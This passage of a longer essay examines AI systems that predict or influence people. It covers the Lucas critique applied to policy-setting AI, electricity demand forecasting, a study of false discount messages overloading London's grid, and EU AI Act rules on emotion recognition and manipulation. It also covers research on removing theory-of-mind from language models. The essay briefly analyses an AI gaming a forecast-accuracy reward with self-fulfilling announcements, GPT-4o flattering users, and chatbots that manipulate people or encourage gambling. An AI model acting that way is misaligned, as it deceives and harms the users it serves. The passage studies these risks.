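The good scores may also partly reflect memory. The language models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are much newer than the epidemic and were probably trained on text about how people behaved during it. Forecasts of an outbreak that began after the models' training would be a better test. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) raises another concern, that studies of this kind have not thoroughly checked how much their results depend on prompt wording. If changing "avoid gatherings" to "limit gatherings" altered the predicted number of deaths, the prediction would mostly reflect the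 wording of the prompt.

Mao and colleagues also found that errors for different age groups can largely cancel out in the total. When they kept contacts in their pre-pandemic pattern and scaled only the total up or down, the model overestimated hospital admissions by just 2% overall, but it overestimated them by 24% for adults under 65 and underestimated them by 10% for older people. A hospital that used this model to plan its geriatric wards would have too few beds. Average approval of a chatbot can similarly hide what happens to a minority of its users.

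Using language models in this way brings psychology back into an aggregate forecast, because a model that predicts who will skip a family dinner under a given rule uses what it has learned about people in general. A health ministry could also use the program to choose announcements for their effect rather than their accuracy.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that governments used to choose economic policies. These models took relations between aggregates, such as inflation and unemployment, from historical data and assumed they would hold under a new policy. Lucas argued that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so it can break the relation that seemed to justify it.

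Suppose, for example, that unemployment in an imaginary country follows the rule

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical economy, people have expected 2% inflation for years, while the actual rate has varied between 1% and 3%. In the records, each extra percentage point of inflation went with half a point less unemployment. The government raises inflation to 4%, expecting unemployment to fall to 4%, and at first it does. Then firms and workers come to expect 4% inflation and build it into prices and wages. Unemployment returns to 5%, and inflation stays at 4%. The relation in the records was real, but it held only while people expected 2% inflation.

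*A realistic agent-based simulation model for COVID-19* (Müller, Balmer and colleagues, 2020) found from German mobile-phone data that people had mostly changed their behaviour before the government's ban on contacts took effect. A model that attributed the whole change to the ban would overestimate the effect of a second ban. Expectations could even reverse the effect of a rule. If a city always closes its restaurants when hospitals are 80% full, people who see occupancy reach 78% may go out for dinner before the closure.

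This matters more for a system that acts than for one that only forecasts. A forecaster can measure its errors and correct a relation that drifts slowly, but a system that sets policy may itself change people's expectations. Suppose an AI that manages a city's electricity has records of ten days on which the power company offered a surprise evening discount for using less power in the late afternoon, and peak demand fell by 5% each time. The AI concludes that a daily discount would make a new power line unnecessary. But once people expect the discount, they may put off other jobs until the evening and create a new peak.

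If the system compares 1,000 policies and its model makes a different error about each, it is also likely to choose one whose benefits the model overestimates. A system that only makes forecasts can have the same errors, but it doesn't use them to choose a policy, so it doesn't favor the largest overestimates.

Even a published forecast can change what people do. Vespignani, one of Gozzi's co-authors, contrasted epidemics with weather (Northeastern University, 2025): "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway." In an epidemic, precautions change the outcome. If a health agency announces that 80% of people will catch a disease and frightened residents then stay at home, the forecast will be wrong but may have saved lives. Training an AI on the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore reward it for announcing self-fulfilling figures. This is why Bengio and colleagues rule out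 training signals that depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers.

Lucas and his followers wanted economists to model how people form expectations and make choices, so that predictions could take account of a new policy. Such a model is psychological, even if it represents only an average household, and a behaviorist genie would have trouble using it. The critique therefore suggests that AI systems that make policy without models of minds could be poor at predicting the effects of their own decisions, even if they are good at predicting what will happen if nothing changes.

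Many aggregate relations are arguably stable enough for routine use. People's expectations have little effect on some of them, and operators can account for slow changes by continually updating the model. When a forecast depends on policy, forecasters can state their assumptions about it. The *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* reports that the hub's scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average. They then failed because new variants of the virus emerged, not because expectations changed. Behavioural epidemic models also show that an aggregate model can include some of people's reactions without a theory of their expectations, as long as those reactions resemble past ones.

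### Forecasting electricity demand

Electricity demand is one of the best cases for that reply. Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so they forecast demand for each hour of the next day. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) writes demand as a sum:

demand = trend + calendar + past demand + weather + error

A forecast that a city will need 900 megawatts (MW) of electricity at six o'clock tomorrow evening might start from a long-run level of 700 MW. It might add 110 MW because tomorrow is a winter weekday, 70 MW because the evening will be cold, and 20 MW because demand has been higher than usual all week.

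Forecasters can predict total electricity demand while knowing almost nothing about any one household, because individual differences mostly cancel out. Suppose a million households each use one kilowatt on average at a given hour, and each typically deviates from that by one kilowatt, independently of the others. Total demand then averages 1,000 MW and typically deviates from that by only 1 MW, or 0.1%, because the typical deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of households.

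Variations in individual households' demand cancel out only if the households act independently. If one in ten of a million households switches on a two-kilowatt kettle at half-time in a football final, demand jumps by 200 MW, or 20%. A forecaster with records of earlier finals can prepare for this without understanding football. Without such records, the forecaster needs another reason to expect many people to do the same thing at once.

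*Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) forecasts France's national electricity demand a day ahead. Its model adds up the effects of the time of year, the day of the week, public and school holidays, temperature, cloud cover and a long-term trend. It adjusts the strength of these effects as new data arrive, which helps it follow changes such as the spread of electric heating. In 2024 its typical error was about 1,000 MW with the best single weather forecast and about 960 MW with three forecasts combined. French demand averages roughly 50,000 MW, so the error is about 2%.

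Some of the remaining structure is physical. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) models the effect of a cold hour on a building's heating as fading exponentially. If a building's time constant is 20 hours, 37% of the effect remains after 20 hours. This predicts demand on the morning after a cold night without representing the building's residents.

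Forecast errors grow in unusual conditions. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) cites an outside analysis of California's heat wave in July 2024, when the grid operator's day-ahead forecast was off by 4.55% on average. A commercial forecast was off by 2.65%, so part of the operator's error came from its method rather than the weather. The operator also misjudged peak demand by 3,211 MW. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) notes that after a hurricane, an operator may have to lower the forecast by hand for areas that have lost their connection. A psychological model would do little to correct these failures because they have little to do with people's beliefs.

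One input to the French model is a three-level variable representing a price signal sent to consumers. The signal gives some households a reason to use less electricity on certain days, and the model has learned how much total demand falls when they do. This estimate requires no theory of why people want to save money. By Lucas's argument, however, it applies only to the current tariff, because people might respond differently if the electricity company sent the signal far more often.

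### False discounts and London's power grid

Electricity companies offer discounts to move demand away from the busiest hours. In *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*, Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020) asked whether false discount messages could move enough demand into those hours to overload the local network, without anyone breaking into a computer system.

The researchers surveyed 5,124 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They showed each person a discount message and asked how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message to friends. Because people often overstate what they would do, the researchers converted the answers into probabilities in several ways. An answer of 5 out of 10 became a 50% probability in the conversion that took answers at face value and 12.5% in the one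 that lowered them most. The researchers then simulated how the message might spread through social networks of a million people.

A separate simulation estimated the effect on Greater London's power grid. The real network data are not public, so the researchers built a substitute from street maps, assuming that power lines run along roads and that every building is a household. They varied how many people owned electric cars, since charging a car uses a lot of electricity and is easy to postpone. In one scenario with a heavily loaded grid, the share of residents who lost power ranged from 5.6% to 100%, depending on how they converted the survey answers and modelled the spread of the message.

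That range is too wide to predict what would happen in London. The results also depend heavily on how much spare capacity the lines have. At one assumed response rate, 35.4% of consumers lost power when each line could carry 10% more than its usual peak, but 1.4% did when each could carry 20% more. The study therefore supports keeping spare capacity and warning the public quickly about false messages more than it supports any particular estimate of the danger.

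Raman and colleagues discuss four limits. Survey answers may not match what people would really do. The simulation covers homes but not offices, factories or hospitals, and it leaves out anything the electricity company might do in response. The scenario doesn't apply to homes where software schedules appliances automatically. The researchers never tested the messages on real customers, so their claim to have "demonstrated" that an adversary can cause city-wide blackouts goes further than their evidence.

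The influence in this scenario comes from combining two very simple models. The aggregate model of demand shows when the grid is busiest and how much extra load it can carry, but not how to make people use more electricity. The psychological model, which any shopkeeper has, assumes that many people will change their plans to save money if they believe an offer is real. It describes no particular person, and the same message goes to everyone. Without the demand model, an attacker might persuade people to use more electricity at an hour when the grid could handle it.

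An attacker needs the assumption about motives only if it has no records of how people respond to discounts. Electricity companies have such records, and the French model reduces them to a single estimated effect. A system that had this estimate and controlled the signal could raise or lower demand without representing motives, much as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered clicks. A ban on psychological models would not prevent this. Banning human models that take the system's own messages as input would, but it would also rule out honest discounts, which make blackouts less likely.

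Neither model is enough to prevent the harm. A forecasting model trained on ordinary weeks treats households as largely independent, but a false message would make them less so. To anticipate the attack, someone has to consider that a stranger might lie to customers and that they might believe it. An engineer can do this once, when deciding how much spare capacity to build, so the program that forecasts tomorrow's demand does not need to model deception.

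## European law on inferring emotions and physical states

A law restricting psychological models needs a definition that companies and courts can apply. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, defines software that infers people's feelings from their bodies. The definition excludes software that detects physical states such as tiredness, so the Act's distinction is close to the one between psychological and physical models.

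### The definition and the ban

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm.

The consequences depend on where someone uses the system. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is "high-risk", a category with extra legal requirements, and Article 50(3) requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. A supermarket may therefore use AI to detect anger in its customers' faces, but not in its cashiers'. The Act is stricter in workplaces and education because workers and students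 depend on the people who would be monitoring them.

Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists happiness, sadness, anger and shame among the emotions. It excludes physical states "such as pain or fatigue". It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses the expression to infer an emotion. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply these rules to examples.

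| What the software does | How the guidelines treat it |
|---|---|
| Counts how often a news presenter smiles | Not emotion recognition |
| Concludes that a person is happy | Emotion recognition |
| Warns a pilot or driver who shows signs of fatigue | Not emotion recognition |
| Listens for anger in the voices of a call centre's customers | Outside the ban, but high-risk |
| Listens for anger in the voices of the call centre's employees | Within the ban |
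| Infers an emotion from the way someone types | Emotion recognition |
| Infers an emotion from what someone has written | Not emotion recognition, because text is not biometric data |

The last two rows can describe the same email. The ban applies if an employer's software detects anger from how hard and fast a worker types, but not if it detects anger from the words "I've had enough of this", although the words are probably better evidence. The distress detectors that chatbot companies run on users' messages are also outside the definition because they analyse words. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), an AI companion could become high-risk if it infers emotions from voice or video calls. A companion that turned the call into text and analysed only the words would seem to avoid this classification.

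The Act is also unclear about mental states other than emotions. The definition mentions intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the example of software that analyses an employee's face in video meetings to detect whether they intend to resign. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions. The Commission's guidelines use the phrase "emotions or intentions" without explaining what an intention is. Article 5(1)(g) separately prohibits systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals by political opinion or religious belief, and it is not limited to work and school.

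The law also distinguishes between inferring individuals' emotions and measuring the mood of a crowd. According to the European Commission, a system that measures the general noise and mood of a stadium is outside the workplace ban because it doesn't infer the emotions of any particular person. The 2026 draft describes cameras used at concerts to send more guards to areas where the mood turns aggressive. It classes them as emotion recognition because they first screen individual faces and voices, even though guards might get the same alert from a system that measured only the crowd.

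### One camera and two inferences

In its 2026 draft, the European Commission describes two systems that use the same inputs: body posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze. Only the first is high-risk. It measures how excited or frustrated players are so that a studio can improve its game. The second detects that a driver is drowsy or suddenly ill, then sounds an alert or stops the car.

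The computations can be almost identical as well. Suppose a camera reports c, the share of the last minute in which a person's eyes were closed, and g, the share in which they looked away from the task. A simple classifier combines the two into a score s and converts it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If engineers fit the classifier to recordings of drivers who nodded off, they might get s = −4 + 20c + 2g. If they fit it to recordings of people who said they were bored, they might get s = −2 + 4c + 5g. For someone with c = 0.15 and g = 0.3, the first version gives a 40% chance of drowsiness and the second a 52% chance of boredom. The numbers are invented, but they show that the two programs can use the same camera, measurements and formula and differ only in three weights.

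Regulating systems by what they infer makes some sense, since an employer acts on the output and not on the weights. But a company can easily change the label on that output. A haulage company could buy the version that detects drowsiness, notice that a well-rested driver gets a high score every afternoon on the same empty motorway, and conclude that he is bored. According to the European Commission, a company cannot avoid the ban by saying that its software detects an angry "attitude" instead of anger. The same reasoning ought to apply to a company that calls boredom fatigue.

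A footnote in the 2025 guidelines goes further and suggests that, for a product on the market, the ban can depend on whether the technology is capable of inferring emotions. Read literally, that could also cover the drowsiness camera, since an engineer could make it detect boredom by replacing three numbers.

The guidelines classify boredom as an emotion. An employer may not use AI to measure it unless a lack of concentration would create a specific danger, for example around hazardous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data to judge the worker's performance.

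Attention is harder to classify. A university may track where students look during an online exam, but it may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. Yet the draft on high-risk systems treats a driver's loss of focus as a physical state, at least when it comes from drowsiness or illness. The camera that Uber installed after the Tempe crash, which chimes when the operator looks away from the road, would probably be lawful because it detects only the direction of the eyes and serves safety. A school would be breaking the law if it used the same camera to infer pupils' interest in a lesson.

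### Pain, illness and stress

A care home might use a camera to score the grimaces of a resident with dementia who can no longer describe their pain. If the software reports pain, it falls outside the definition of emotion recognition. If it reports distress, it probably falls within it, since the Commission wants "emotion" understood broadly. The home could still use it, because the resident is neither a worker nor a student, but the system would be high-risk. A carer needs to know about both pain and distress, and a grimace may not reveal which one the resident feels. Pain is also an odd example of a purely physical state, because studying it can involve asking people what they feel, as studying sadness does. The force limits for robot arms, for example, rest partly on what volunteers said they felt.

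The Act can still apply to software that infers physical states. If a warehouse analysed how its workers walk to find out who has a bad back, this would not be emotion recognition, but it could be high-risk under another rule, which covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, including their health. The European Commission gives the example of software that assigns patients to stages of a disease according to their gait. Strangely, this part of the Act forbids an employer to infer that a worker is sad but allows the employer, with safeguards, to infer that the worker is injured, which could lead to dismissal just as easily. Data protection law limits both inferences.

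Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but software meant to detect burnout or depression at work remains prohibited. Both rules fit depression, an illness that doctors recognise largely by the patient's mood. In practice the prohibition is likely to prevail, because the Commission reads the medical exception narrowly. For therapy, the exception covers only certified medical devices, and general monitoring of well-being doesn't qualify.

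If a worker's heart rate rises from 70 to 110 beats a minute, the cause may be stairs, too much coffee, a fever or an argument. A watch that displays "110" is reporting a measurement, but it would be inferring an emotion if it displayed "anxious". "Stressed" is harder to classify because it could mean either a bodily reaction or a feeling. The Commission treats inferring stress at work as part of the ban, and an employer can't justify general stress monitoring as a health or safety measure. An accountant's employer therefore may not use a watch to monitor stress, but a chemical plant may if elevated stress would be dangerous there and no less intrusive method would work.

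Under the 2026 draft, a watch that infers from heart rate and voice that its owner is sad or bored is high-risk, even if only the owner sees the result.

### The scientific dispute

Recital 44 justifies the ban on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable and intrusive. As evidence that it is unreliable, the European Commission cites *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. The review found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the way people express an emotion varies greatly with culture and situation, and a scowl often means something else, such as concentration.

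Some invented figures show why "more often than chance" isn't good enough for judging an individual. Suppose an office worker is angry 4% of the time and scowls during 30% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. When the camera sees a scowl, the chance that the worker is angry is

(0.04 × 0.3) / (0.04 × 0.3 + 0.96 × 0.05) = 20%

Four out of five alerts would be false, and the camera would also miss 70% of the angry moments.

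Other researchers are more optimistic about inferring emotions from faces. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and reported that people in different regions tend to make the same expressions in similar situations. This is evidence that expressions are less tied to culture than critics believe. It doesn't establish what any one person feels, since someone may smile at a wedding while unhappy.

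The criticism applies less to fatigue than to emotions. Drooping eyelids are ambiguous too, but a manufacturer can check a drowsiness detector against drivers' reaction times or how often they drift out of lane. Sadness and pain have no comparable test. The science therefore supports excluding fatigue better than it supports excluding pain.

Better technology would weaken one of the Act's two grounds for the ban and strengthen the other. A camera that recognised anger correctly every time would remove the scientific objection, but it would intrude on workers far more than one that is usually wrong, and employees still couldn't easily refuse it. Intrusion is therefore the stronger reason for the ban, but it makes the exclusion of pain from the ban harder to defend, because many people would rather hide their pain from an employer too.

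### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) and (b) apply to AI systems regardless of what kind of human model they have. Point (a) bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if the aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Point (b) applies the same tests of distortion and harm to systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

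These bans can therefore cover systems that the emotion rules miss. Software that learned from clicks alone to keep a gambler playing until he lost his house could fall under them, even if it contained no model of addiction, and so could a chatbot that did the same through text. An advertising screen that infers moods from the faces of passers-by is outside the workplace ban, but it could still breach Article 5(1)(a) if it used those inferences to manipulate people in a way that caused them serious harm.

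The harm requirement excludes a lot of manipulation. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary influenced people covertly and effectively, but cost each of them a few cents at most. If a shopping site manipulated ten million customers into wasting two euros each, they would lose 20 million euros in total, and a court would have to decide whether such small losses add up to significant harm.

The article covers unintended effects on behaviour, but it is less clear when a technique that emerged from training is "purposefully" manipulative. For example, nobody at OpenAI set out to make GPT-4o flatter people in April 2025. Carroll and colleagues' definition of manipulation avoids this problem because it doesn't require a person to have intended the effect.

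A ban on effects is also slower and harder to enforce than a ban on inferring emotions. A regulator may need an experiment like the persuasion studies, with thousands of participants and a control group, to show that a chatbot distorts behaviour. The sales brochure may be enough to show that an employer's software infers anger. Garrabrant made a similar point about overseers. However, the emotion ban also covers employers who would have done nothing harmful with the inferences.

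### Neural data

Two American states have based legal protection on the source of the data. California amended its consumer privacy law in 2024 to protect "neural data", meaning information from measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system. The definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Colorado had added neural data to its privacy law a few months earlier, but only where a company uses or intends to use the data to identify people. UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, also addresses other data that allow inferences about mental states.

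A rule based on the source of the data protects a brain recording before anyone has decided what to infer from it. This is useful because a company could record brain activity to measure sleep today and analyse the same files for anxiety in five years. But the rule treats harmless uses the same as sensitive ones, because the signals that move an artificial hand are neural data as much as those that reveal a mood. It also doesn't cover what a company can learn without a sensor on the nervous system. A network that predicts how a sentence will affect the language regions of the brain measures nothing in the reader, so its predictions would fall outside California's definition.

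The European Commission counts electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, as a source of biometric data, so the AI Act needs no separate category for it. The Act's ban therefore covers a headset that infers an employee's anger, but not one that detects fatigue.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also has a condition about identification like Colorado's. It counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this condition, and the Commission relies on the omission. But Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under Recital 14, the Act's concept of biometric data should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's. If a court therefore read the condition into the Act, the ban would not cover a camera used to infer the moods of workers it could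 not identify.

Applying the three approaches to the same cases shows how little they overlap.

| Case | Emotion rules | Ban on manipulative techniques | California's neural-data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer's camera infers that a worker is sad | Ban applies | Applies only with manipulation and significant harm | Not neural data |
| Software infers from emails that a worker is angry | Outside | Applies only with manipulation and significant harm | Not neural data |
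| An EEG headset detects a pilot's fatigue | Outside | Outside | Neural data |
| A chatbot trained on ratings encourages a user's gambling | Outside | May apply, depending on "purposefully" and the harm | Not neural data |
| An adversary steers clicks toward one of two squares | Outside | Harm too small | Not neural data |

### Enforcement and postponed duties

The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education has applied since February 2, 2025, but the rules for enforcing it only began to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) states that in May 2026, member states were still designating enforcement authorities and had little practical experience with the prohibitions. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal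 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The European Commission reviewed the bans and left them unchanged. Its consultation drew 547 responses, including several calls to prohibit emotion recognition in other sensitive settings, such as migration. The Commission replied that it had no evidence that the high-risk rules would be insufficient there, though those rules had not yet started to apply. It also concluded that the manipulation bans already cover the worst companion chatbots and addictive designs, and it promised to keep monitoring both.

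The EU then postponed the high-risk rules for emotion recognition and other listed uses to December 2, 2027, through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) reports that the law also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, from December 2, 2026. For systems whose makers did not intend such output, the ban depends on whether the output is reasonably foreseeable and whether the safeguards are adequate, so it is closer to the manipulation ban than to the rules on emotions.

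According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Because of the delay, a shop that installs a mood-reading camera in 2027 could keep using it for years without the high-risk duties. It must still tell customers about the camera, because the duty to inform people has applied since August 2, 2026. The Commission's guidance on that duty appeared in the EU's Official Journal on November 12, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026).

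Guidance on the line between emotions and physical states is still provisional. The 2025 guidelines remain the Commission's interpretation of the emotion ban, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The draft with the examples of the gamer and the driver was open for comment until July 23, 2026. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, says the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

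Regulators can also use older laws such as the GDPR. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop, according to Future of Privacy Forum. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not biometric data, and considered whether the bank's interests justified the analysis, given how little power employees have to object. Regulators could apply the same test to an employer who searches workers' emails for anger, which the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition does not cover.

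## Removing knowledge of minds from language models

The AI Act restricts what an employer may infer about a worker, but not what the employer's language model has already learned about people. STEM AI and the behaviorist genie would need a system that lacks knowledge of minds, although it could still contain facts about heart rates or the number of cars on a bridge. Developers can keep this knowledge out from the start or try to remove it later.

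### Systems that never learned about minds

AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. DeepMind trained it on structures that biologists had measured. Those data slightly reflect human interests, because biologists tend to measure proteins that matter in medicine, but a program couldn't learn from them how to frighten or flatter anyone.

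AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, started with only the rules of chess, shogi or Go and learned by playing against itself. When it searches for a good move, it represents an opponent who also chooses strong moves. This is a model of an agent, which Garrabrant and Shah also wanted to exclude. But the imagined opponent never gets tired or overconfident, so the model contains very little about people.

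In both tasks, a computer can score an answer without human judgment, by comparing predicted atomic positions with measured ones or by applying the rules of the game. The training data contain no human conversation, and the output is a shape or a move. Few tasks outside mathematics, games and parts of natural science are like this, and some games are not either. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances, so a program has to win people's cooperation. Meta's Cicero (2022) learned to do this from records of human games and messages.

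Language models are at the other extreme, since people wrote most of their training text for other people to read.

### Testing whether a model tracks beliefs

Developers who want to find out whether a model has lost its knowledge of minds usually give it the false-belief task, which psychologists developed for children. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes for a run. While he is out, his wife Linda moves them to a key cabinet. Someone who tracks James's belief will predict that he will look in the drawer. Three control versions change what he knows or where the keys are.

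| What happens | Where the keys are | Where James will look |
|---|---|---|
| Linda moves the keys while James is out | Cabinet | Drawer |
| James watches her move them | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| She moves them while he is out, then tells him | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| She finds the keys and leaves them there | Drawer | Drawer |

The controls are essential because a program that always names the first place mentioned would answer "drawer" and pass the false-belief version without representing anyone's belief. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites two criteria for a valid test. The task must require separating another person's mental state from one's own knowledge, and researchers must rule out simpler explanations such as keyword matching.

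Researchers disagree about whether language models meet this standard. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Michal Kosinski, who had an assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But Tomer Ullman found that small changes confused an earlier model, GPT-3.5. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent so the person could see the popcorn, but the model often still predicted that the person would believe the bag contained chocolate.

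In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on 192 short stories of this kind. They measured the probability each model gave to the object's old and new locations as the next word. If a model gives "box" 6% and "basket" 3%, the log odds are ln(6/3) = 0.69 in favour of the box. A model that tracks beliefs should favour the old location more when the character was absent during the move. Only 14 of the models did so reliably. The best models got 74.5% of the stories right, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. Larger models did better, but the largest tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the leading commercial systems can do.

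Trott and colleagues also compared stories ending "John thinks the book is in the…" with ones ending "John looks for the book in the…". Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "thinks", and the effect was about as strong in people as in models. The statistics of language could therefore explain this tendency in people. People were more sensitive to what John had seen than any model tested, however, so those statistics could not fully explain that sensitivity.

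Results from other open models also suggest that belief tracking does not simply improve with general language skill. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) found that newer models had improved at reading comprehension without comparable progress on theory of mind.

The dispute over whether language models understand minds matters less for manipulation than for psychology. A model that can predict which lie a person will believe is equally useful to a fraudster whether it relies on word patterns or reasons about the person's beliefs. But the ability may be harder to remove from a model that relies on word patterns, because such a model may have no distinct representation of belief to delete.

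### Looking inside the models

Researchers can look for such a representation by training a probe on a model's internal activity and checking whether the probe can recover what James believes. According to *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have found internal representations of the model's own beliefs and those of others. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* studies the steps a model takes to retrieve what a character believes. Researchers have to change the internal activity to find out whether the model uses these representations of beliefs, as they do when studying a chatbot's model of its user.

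Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, disabled units linked to thinking about minds in 20 open language models. To find these units, they compared activity on stories about people's beliefs with activity on similar stories that didn't require thinking about minds. In one of these comparison stories, a printed bus timetable is out of date because the agency has since changed a departure time. The timetable is wrong in much the same way as a person with a false belief, but it has no beliefs. The researchers selected the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, at most 1% of all units, and set them to zero.

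Switching off the most responsive units lowered scores on theory-of-mind tasks slightly more than switching off the same number of the least responsive units, averaged over the models and ways of choosing units. It also lowered scores on tasks about implied meaning, such as recognising irony. In further tests on some of the models, it damaged entity tracking (following which object is where as a story changes) about as much. Tests of grammar and simple inference showed no clear decline, but the researchers couldn't establish that implied meaning had declined more than those abilities.

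This suggests that belief tracking shares mechanisms with other skills a scientific assistant would need. For example, if a chemist writes "the blue flask is now empty, use the other one", the assistant has to work out which flask the chemist means and what it contains. If developers deleted the shared mechanisms, the assistant would lose this ability too.

Training a model not to talk about minds is also different from removing its ability to reason about them. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that safety training makes models less willing to attribute minds to themselves and, as a side effect, to animals. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes experiments that disabled the mechanisms behind this training. Belief-tracking scores changed by −1.43 percentage points on one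 test and +0.17 on another. Neither change was statistically significant, so the training had evidently changed what the models claimed about minds without affecting their ability to reason about them.

### A small set of sensitive parameters

Theory-of-mind ability appeared much easier to remove in a study by Wu and colleagues. They report in their abstract that changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters significantly reduces its theory-of-mind performance. A version of the study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, according to Stevens News, the press service of Stevens Institute of Technology.

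To find these parameters, the researchers gave each model false-belief tasks and controls like the ones about James. For every parameter, they calculated the gradient g, which is how fast the model's error on a task changes as that parameter changes. They then averaged the squares over n tasks:

sensitivity = (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) / n

A parameter with gradients of 3 and −3 on two tasks has a sensitivity of 9, while one with gradients of 0.1 and −0.1 has a sensitivity of 0.01. The researchers selected the most sensitive parameters in each part of the network and dropped any that were also among the most sensitive for ordinary web text. They replaced each remaining parameter with the average value of the unselected parameters around it. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, this changed at most about 240,000 of the eight billion parameters. Changing randomly chosen parameters instead had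 almost no effect.

The table shows results for six of the 15 models. The average score covers false-belief tasks and their controls. The middle column covers only false beliefs about a container's contents, as in the popcorn example. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word or word fragment, so lower is better.

| Model | Average score (%) | False beliefs about contents (%) | Perplexity |
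|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60.8 → 51.7 | 87.5 → 96.0 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 → 50.9 | 68.5 → 67.0 | 6.25 → 6.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 → 43.4 | 55.0 → 25.0 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.3 → 38.1 | 18.5 → 54.5 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 74.0 → 73.0 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

Llama 3 8B's perplexity rose by 21%, though Wu and colleagues call the changes in perplexity marginal. Most of the altered models also did worse on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Scores on moral scenarios and logical fallacies fell more than scores on high-school mathematics or general facts, which sometimes improved. The models also became much worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, though this requires no knowledge of minds.

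That failure fits the explanation Wu and colleagues propose. Most of the models use rotary position encoding, which represents word order by rotating parts of each word's internal representation by an angle that depends on the word's position. If each position adds 10 degrees, two words three places apart always differ by 30 degrees, wherever they are in the text. Changing the sensitive parameters disrupted this encoding, and the models then directed attention to the wrong words. Jamba doesn't use rotary encoding, and the researchers found no set of parameters that lowered its score when changed.

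So the parameters probably don't store knowledge of minds. Damaging them can still impair performance on false-belief tasks, because a model must keep track of who put what where and who was present, which is difficult without an accurate representation of position.

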